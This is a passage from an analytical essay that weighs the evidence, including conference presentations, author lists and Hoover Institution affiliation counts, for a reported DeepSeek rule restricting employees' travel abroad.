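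It is harder to establish who went. *DeepSeek's Next-Gen Tech Leaked Early; Liang Wenfeng Wins ACL2025 Best Paper Award*, an article on an obscure website, reports that the paper won a best paper award and that its first author, Yuan Jingyang, presented it at the conference. The source is weak, and "presented" could mean he gave the talk by video. The claim is still plausible, because first authors usually present their own work and few would want to miss receiving an award.

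However, Yuan is not a good test of the rule. Yuan appears on the paper under both DeepSeek and Peking University, with a university email address, whereas Liang and another DeepSeek author, Zeng Wangding, have company addresses. Yuan was most likely a student interning at DeepSeek, or someone with a joint post. A personnel department collecting employees' passports might overlook an intern, and an intern with a degree to finish could more easily refuse.

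The author who reportedly went to Vienna was the only one of the twelve DeepSeek authors with a second affiliation. A rule that applied only to full employees would produce this result. But students are often first authors, so it could easily have happened without any rule, and it is almost no evidence that one exists.

According to the same article, Yuan told the audience that the method could let a model handle a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and that DeepSeek would use it in its next frontier model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper on a model from that December, cites the work. If the article is right, someone with inside knowledge discussed DeepSeek's plans in front of foreign researchers, the kind of disclosure the passport rule was supposedly meant to prevent. DeepSeek had already published the method in February, so there was less left to give away. Still, the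 reported talk suggests that by July the company was not trying to keep everyone who knew its plans inside China.

Even a trip abroad by a full employee with no university post would refute only a total ban. A holiday would be stronger evidence against travel restrictions than a conference, because DeepSeek benefits from a prize-winning talk and so has a reason to allow that trip.

It would be more useful to look at many papers. Someone could record who presented DeepSeek's and Alibaba's papers at conferences in China and abroad, before and after March 2025, though nobody appears to have tried this. If DeepSeek's employees kept presenting in China but left foreign conferences to students and outside co-authors, and Alibaba's employees showed no such change, that would be real evidence of a restriction at DeepSeek. Slides and transcripts like those Underline offers for the Vienna paper could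 help identify speakers, but they would not always show where the speakers were.

### What the author lists can show

DeepSeek's papers give some idea of how many people a rule for researchers could have covered. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Zegart and Johnston (2025) counted 223 authors on five papers from January 2024 to early 2025. That is far more than the roughly 130 staff The Decoder reported in March 2025.

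Part of the gap comes from authors who do no research. The December 2024 paper on DeepSeek's V3 model has 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 in labelling data and 17 in business and compliance, with two people in more than one group. But even the 148 outnumber the reported staff of 130. Some were presumably interns, others may have worked for High-Flyer or left, and the reported figure may be too low. A rule covering every researcher might therefore have applied to closer to 150 people than 100.

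A rule for "key" employees could have covered far fewer people. The R1 paper names 18 core contributors among its 194 authors, and Zegart and Johnston found 31 people, including Liang, who had worked on all five papers. A manager could have used either group to identify the people whose departure would hurt the company most, though no report suggests that anyone did.

Zegart and Johnston found that 15 of the 201 authors with known affiliations had a current one in the United States, but this does not prove that DeepSeek's people could leave China. The data are from February 2025, before the passport story, and come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that seems to mix up records of people who share a name. The current American affiliations include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely places to find someone who trains language models for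 DeepSeek. The catalogue also lists Liang as moving back and forth between China and the United States, which does not match the usual account of a Zhejiang University graduate who set up a hedge fund in China.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers. They added the papers on V3.2 and V4, counted 356 authors in all, and again found 31 people named on every paper. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people, and none of them had dropped off the author lists in the year after the passport story. This doesn't show that the passport rule kept them at DeepSeek, because a lab can go on naming people who have left if a new model builds on their work. Their names on the V4 paper don't prove that they still worked there in April 2026, or that they were in China.

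In 2025, 14 of the 28 people in this group with known affiliations had only Chinese ones. A year later, the number was 10 out of 31. It is much more likely that the catalogue's records changed than that at least four of DeepSeek's most important researchers acquired a foreign affiliation while the company was supposedly keeping them at home. The update gives the group's median number of citations a year earlier as roughly 700, but the 2025 study put it at 501, so either the data or the method must have changed.

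The total of 356 is cumulative, so it would not fall even if half the authors resigned. The increase is more informative. Two further papers added 133 names, under a stricter rule for whom to include. Most of these people probably began working with DeepSeek after the passport story was public, though some will have been interns. If the story put off any applicants, they were too few to stop the research group from growing.
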